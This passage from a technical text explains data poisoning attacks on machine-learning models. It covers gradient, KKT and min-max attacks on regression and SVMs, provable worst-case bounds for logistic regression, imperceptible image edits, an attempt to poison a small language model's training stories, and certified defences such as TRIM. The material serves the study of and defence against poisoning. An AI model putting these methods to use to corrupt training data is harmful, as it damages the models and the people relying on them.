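Raising y by one unit moves the slope by 0.2 at x = 4 and by 0.05 at x = 1. It also moves the point's own fitted value by the point's leverage, which is 0.8 at x = 4 and 0.05 at x = 1. Someone who controls the response at x = 4 can therefore move the line there almost wherever they like, while the line's height at x = 1 depends mostly on the other points.

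In least squares, leverage depends only on the features, so a defender can use it to choose which responses to verify without knowing whether any have been altered. If the attacker can also change features, the size of the poisoning gradient is a better guide to which points to check. For the slope, the poisoning gradient is −0.08 per unit of x at (4, 0) and +0.03 at (1, 1).

### Where the search can get stuck

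Take the four points at (1, 1) and let an attacker add a fifth with y = 1 and any x from −4 to 4. The refitted slope is (4 + x)/(4 + x²), and the loss on the clean points is 2(1 − slope)². Climbing this loss leads to different places from different starts:

| Starting x | Final x | Slope | Clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.47 | 1.06 | 0.007 |
| Above 1 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Below 0 | −4 | 0 | 2 |

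A defender who tried only x = 0.5 would conclude that changing the data can barely damage the fit. The search has found a local maximum, where any small move reduces the damage, but another point does much more damage.

Here we can prove that 2 is the worst case. If the fitted slope were a negative number t, the clean points' gradient at t would be 4(t − 1), which is below −4, so the added point's gradient would have to exceed 4 to cancel it. The added point's gradient is tx² − x, which can't exceed 4 when t is negative. So no allowed point can make the slope negative, and none can raise it above 1.06.

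Such proofs are much harder when there are many parameters. A search then gives only a lower bound on the worst case, as in the audits of published results.

### From support vector machines to regression

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used this kind of search to add a mislabelled image to a classifier's training data. The hinge loss has a corner, so their gradient is valid only while no training point reaches or leaves it. They therefore took small steps and updated the fit after each one.

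They trained the classifier on 100 images to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. In the runs they show, adding one image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The search for that image began with an ordinary image given the wrong label, and the final error was far higher than mislabeling alone caused. But one image in 100 is a sizeable share of the data, and the results varied widely between runs.

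For a linear classifier, the loss being maximised had no upper limit as the added point moved away from the data, so the point had to be confined to a region. The worst case therefore depends on which values the attacker may use. Just checking that every feature lies within a plausible range limits the damage.

In an approach Mei and Zhu (2015) called machine teaching, the attacker first chooses the parameters the model should learn, then looks for the smallest change to the training data that produces them. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) report in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* that Mei and Zhu applied this approach to support vector machines, linear regression and logistic regression. Mei and Zhu's logistic regression test used one dataset of spam emails and artificial target parameters, which the altered data came close to producing.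 They did not prove that any smaller change would have failed.

In regression, an attacker can also choose the response y from a continuous range. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, therefore optimised the features and the response together. In one case, their attack multiplied the model's mean squared error by about 156. In a model that set doses of the blood thinner warfarin, it changed the doses of 75% of patients by 93% on average.

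In their formula, the gradient in y is proportional to how far the prediction at the added point has already moved, if the attacker wants to move predictions away from the clean model's. The search therefore keeps pushing y in the same direction until it reaches the edge of the allowed range. A second attack needed only rough statistics of the training data and some access to the model's predictions, and it was slightly less effective, so keeping the training data secret offers limited protection.

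### Edits too small to see

Koh and Liang applied the gradient to existing images instead of added ones. They took a neural network already trained on other photographs and fitted only its last layer to tell dogs from fish, which amounts to logistic regression on the features the rest of the network computes. The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly.

For each of the 591, they tried to flip the prediction by changing training images too slightly for a person to notice. There were 1,800 training images to choose from:

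| Training images edited | Test predictions flipped |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 10 | all but one |

Each success in the table used a separate training set, edited to target one test image, so the table doesn't show that ten edits ruined the whole model. But when Koh and Liang targeted 30 photographs of the same dog together, altering one training image flipped the predictions for 16 of them.

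The edits barely changed the pixels but greatly changed the features that the last layer used, moving an altered image about as far as a typical training image lies from the centre of its class. A check on those features might therefore catch edits that people miss. Images that were already ambiguous or mislabelled gave the attacker the most control, because their residuals were large. Koh and Liang also expected the attack to become harder with more training data, which is consistent with the role of leverage. This dataset had more features than images, so each image could strongly affect the fitted parameters in some direction.

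### Three approximations to the worst case

The gradient search is slow because it refits the model and solves a linear system with the Hessian at every step. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) compares it with two methods that avoid this repeated computation.

The first alternative, like machine teaching, starts from parameters the attacker wants the model to learn. These parameters should predict the test data badly. They should also fit the clean training data fairly well, because otherwise no small set of added points could produce them. The attacker then looks for added points whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at these parameters. In the example above, the clean gradient at a slope of 0 is −4, so the added point needs −xy = 4. With y = 1, this gives x = −4 without any search or refit. The method is called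 KKT after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which generalise the zero-gradient condition.

The min-max approximation instead changes the objective so that the attacker maximises the loss on the clean and added data together, the same loss that fitting the model minimises. With a convex loss, this turns the bilevel problem into a convex one. The change is reasonable only if the attacker wants to harm predictions in general, since the training loss gives little information about the error on one chosen input.

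The table shows results for a support vector machine that filters spam. It was trained on about 4,100 emails and had an error of 2.9% on clean data. The attacker added poisons equal to 3% of the clean data.

| Method | Test error | Test error if the attacker can't see the test data | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 18.3% | 10.9% | nearly 5 hours |
| KKT | 22.5% | 16.5% | 27 seconds |
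| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% | 28 minutes |

The gradient search is the most direct method, but it found the weakest attack. It can stop at a local maximum, and it depends most on knowing the test data. A defender who uses it alone could badly underestimate the risk. All three attacks got past common filters for unusual data, so data that pass these filters can still be harmful.

Koh and colleagues also proved that if the allowed features for each class form a convex region in a two-class logistic regression or support vector machine, copies of just two distinct points, one per class, can produce any parameters that a set of added points can produce. The search for the worst case therefore needs to place only two points, however many the attacker may add. The theorem allows fractional copies, though, and Costa and colleagues note that it may not preserve a required number of added points in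 each class.

### Trying to prove that an attack is the worst

Costa and colleagues looked for attacks on penalised logistic regression that are provably the worst possible. Their attacker adds a fixed number of points with fixed labels, chooses features between 0 and 1, and maximises the loss on the clean data. In the notation used here, the fitted parameters satisfy

−Σᵢ aᵢyᵢxᵢ + λθ = 0,

where aᵢ is the probability the model gives to the wrong label of observation i. This equation is difficult for a solver because aᵢ is a curved function of θ and, for the added points, it multiplies the unknown features.

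To handle the curved function, let t = −yθᵀx, so that an observation's loss is log(1 + eᵗ). For every a between 0 and 1,

log(1 + eᵗ) + a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a) − at ≥ 0,

and the left side is zero only if a equals σ(t), the correct probability. Costa and colleagues let the solver choose each a freely but require the left sides to add up to zero or less. Since none of them can be negative, each must be zero, which forces every a to its correct value. The zero-gradient equation replaces the sum of the terms at with −λ‖θ‖², which leaves a single convex condition.

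For the unknown features, introducing a variable h = ax for each added point makes the zero-gradient equation linear. The only remaining nonconvex conditions are at = −yθᵀh, one for each added point, and these involve at most products of two variables.

A solver can work on such products by dividing the variables' ranges into boxes, bounding the damage within each box and discarding boxes that can't contain the worst attack. This requires limits on the coefficients. With n clean and q added observations, the penalty guarantees that

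‖θ̂‖ < √((n + q) log 2 / λ).

For 100 observations in total and λ = 2, no attack can make the coefficient vector longer than 5.9.

The experiments covered eight datasets, adding poisoned points equal to 5% to 20% of the number of clean training points. Ordinary local searches took less than a second on average for every dataset except spam. Adding 5% reduced test accuracy by 26 percentage points for spam, 13 for forged banknotes and only 1.4 for breast biopsies. Adding more barely changed the accuracy for spam, but the loss on clean data kept rising, because predicted probabilities can get worse without changing the predicted label.

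Proving that an attack was the worst possible was much harder than finding one. None of the 128 runs completed the proof within the one-hour limit. The table shows the results at that limit for four datasets with 5% poisons. The simple bound needs no solver and is approximately (n + q) log 2.

| Dataset | Clean loss under the best attack found | Upper bound from the reformulation | Simple bound |
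|---|---|---|---|
| Breast biopsies | 45.6 | 73.8 | 149.0 |
| Banknotes | 210.0 | 248.6 | 300.1 |
| Spam | 913 | 967 | 1,004 |
| Stock market | 262.0 | 272.9 | 273.1 |

For banknotes, the upper bound on the clean loss under any attack is 18% above the loss caused by the strongest attack found. For biopsies, the gap is 62%, and we can't tell whether a much stronger attack exists or the bound is loose. The stock-market gap is small because the clean model was right only 51% of the time, so an attack could do little further damage.

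When the solver worked on the original zero-gradient equation, its upper bounds never improved on the simple bound. With the reformulation, they improved on it in all 32 combinations of dataset and budget, though the gain shrank as the number of poisons grew. The bounds also allow feature values that no real observation could have, which makes them safe for a defender but perhaps too pessimistic.

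### Attacks on neural networks

The proof that a zero-gradient condition can replace the inner fit does not hold for neural networks, but an attacker can still use the gradient of their objective with respect to the training data to choose edits. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) computed this gradient with the EK-FAC approximation to the curvature. To make a small network assign a chosen label to one test image, they edited 100 of its 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images. After each set of edits, they repeated only the last pass of training.

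Each of 200 test images was paired with all ten labels, and the probability of the chosen label rose in all 2,000 trials. The network's top prediction matched the chosen label in 37% of trials, up from 10% before the edits. The initial rate was 10% because the network already predicted one of the ten labels for each image.

The edits transferred weakly to a network with a different architecture, and their effect faded with longer retraining. This agrees with the earlier finding that influence estimates predict the results of a short period of further training better than those of a complete refit.

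Language models were harder to change. Rosser and colleagues edited 100 stories in the training data of a model with 8 million parameters, trying to make it prefer one animal's name to another. The probabilities usually moved in the intended direction, but the edits changed which name was more probable at only about 0.1% of positions. In a separate test on simple ciphers, a model that was confident of the right answer barely changed. The researchers found no good evidence that such attacks would survive the full training of a language model.

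An average success rate can also hide large differences between targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tested Witches' Brew, the attack from the previous section that changes images imperceptibly and keeps their labels correct. They altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images to make a network give one of nine wrong labels to an image of a plane. The attack succeeded 79% of the time on average, but it worked in every run for 59% of the image-label combinations and in fewer than 40% of runs for 17% of them.

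The attack's success rate varied with how consistently networks trained on clean data had labelled an image correctly during training. For planes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the most consistently labelled images and 94% of the time on the least consistent. Part of this difference may be trivial, because a clean network sometimes already gives the attacker's label to an image that is hard to classify. Confidence at the end of training was a poor substitute for this consistency, because images with very high final confidence but a less consistent history were still easy to attack.

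Xu and colleagues recommend judging attacks by their success on the hardest targets. This is a fair test of an attack's power, but a defender should look at the easiest targets, since an attacker may be free to choose among them. The consistency measure can help find these targets, but it should be used with some caution. In a random sample of planes, its correlation with the success of Witches' Brew was only −0.14. On a dataset with 200 classes and fewer images per class, the least consistent images were harder to attack than the most consistent ones.

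### What a penalty does to the damage

Since a penalty lowers every leverage, it may seem an obvious defence, but the regression example shows why it can disappoint. The table adds the point (4, 0) to the four clean points at (1, 1), with a penalty of (λ/2)θ²:

| λ | Slope before | Slope after | Clean loss before | Clean loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1.39 |
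| 16 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 1.28 | 1.58 |

As the penalty grows, the poison moves the slope less and adds less to the clean loss. But the final loss is higher, because the penalty itself also raises the clean loss. At λ = 16, the penalty alone raises it as much as the poison does without a penalty.

In the spam experiments, Koh and colleagues found that stronger penalties generally raised the error after an attack. They suggest that a heavily penalised model is less able to fit the clean and poisoned points at the same time. They contrast this with a 2019 study of image classifiers by Demontis and colleagues, in which weaker penalties made attacks more effective. That study had few training images relative to the number of features, so individual points probably had more leverage for a penalty to reduce.

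How the defender chooses λ also matters. Costa and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which the attacker anticipated that the defender would tune the penalty. As the number of poisoned points grew, the tuned penalty became stronger and pushed the coefficients towards zero. A defender should therefore compare several values of λ by their loss after a simulated attack as well as on clean data.

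### Certified bounds on the damage

A certified bound is a limit that no allowed attack can exceed, including attacks nobody has thought of. The min-max idea gives one that is easy to derive. Write C(θ) for the loss on the clean data and M(θ) for the largest loss that any allowed point can have at θ. If the attacker adds q points and no loss is negative, then for every θ

C(θ̂) ≤ C(θ) + qM(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

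The clean loss at the poisoned fit θ̂ is at most the total loss there, which also includes the poisons and the penalty. Since θ̂ minimises the total loss, that value is no greater than the total loss at any other θ, where each poison contributes at most M(θ). Replacing each poison's loss with M(θ) therefore gives an upper bound on the clean loss at θ̂. The defender can choose the θ that minimises this bound, which is a convex problem if the loss is convex.

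For the fifth point with y = 1 and x from −4 to 4, the best choice is θ = 0, which gives a bound of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, compared with a true worst case of 2. In logistic regression, θ = 0 gives (n + q) log 2, the simple bound from the table of attacks. That bound doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy, because a misclassified observation has a loss of at least log 2, and every observation could be misclassified without the total loss exceeding the bound. A better choice of θ can give a more useful bound.

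Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) used this approach to certify classifiers that first discard points far from the centre of their class. This limits M(θ) by excluding extreme points. According to Koh and colleagues, the method could certify protection for two image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of dogs and fish, but not for datasets of spam emails or film reviews. Later attacks did the most harm on those two text datasets.

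The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The rule for discarding points stays fixed. If the defender computes the class centres from poisoned data, an attacker can move them. With 30% as many poisons as clean points, one such attack on the digits raised the test error by 39 percentage points.
- The rule discards no clean points, or so few that their loss doesn't matter.
- The loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on new data. The bound itself covers only the former.

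It also limits only the average loss, so a model protected against attacks on its overall performance can still be easy to attack on a single chosen input. Koh and Liang used the same dog and fish images and could flip most individual predictions by editing one training image.

Jagielski and colleagues proved a bound for linear regression that needs no limit on the poisons' values. Suppose there are n clean points and αn poisons, with α below 1. Their defence, TRIM, looks for the n points and the parameters that together give the lowest loss. Since it could choose the n clean points and their original fit, the loss of the chosen set can't be higher than the original loss. At least (1 − α)n of the chosen points are clean, so the mean squared error on those points is at most 1/(1 − α) times the original loss, or 1.25 times when α = 0.2.

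The defender has to know how many poisons there are, and the bound does not cover the clean points left out. The bound also applies only to the best possible choice of n points. The practical algorithm alternates between fitting the model and choosing the points with the smallest residuals, and it may stop at a local minimum. In the experiments, the algorithm still kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's.

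A defender can also work out the minimum number of poisoned points needed for a particular outcome. The gradients of the added points must cancel the clean gradient at the parameters the attacker wants, and each allowed point can contribute only a limited amount. If there are four clean points at (1, 1), and added points must have y = 1 and x between −4 and 4, one added point can bring the slope to 0. To bring it to −1, the added points must supply a total gradient of 8, and each can supply at most 0.25 at that slope, so the attacker would need at least 32 points, eight times the number of clean ones.
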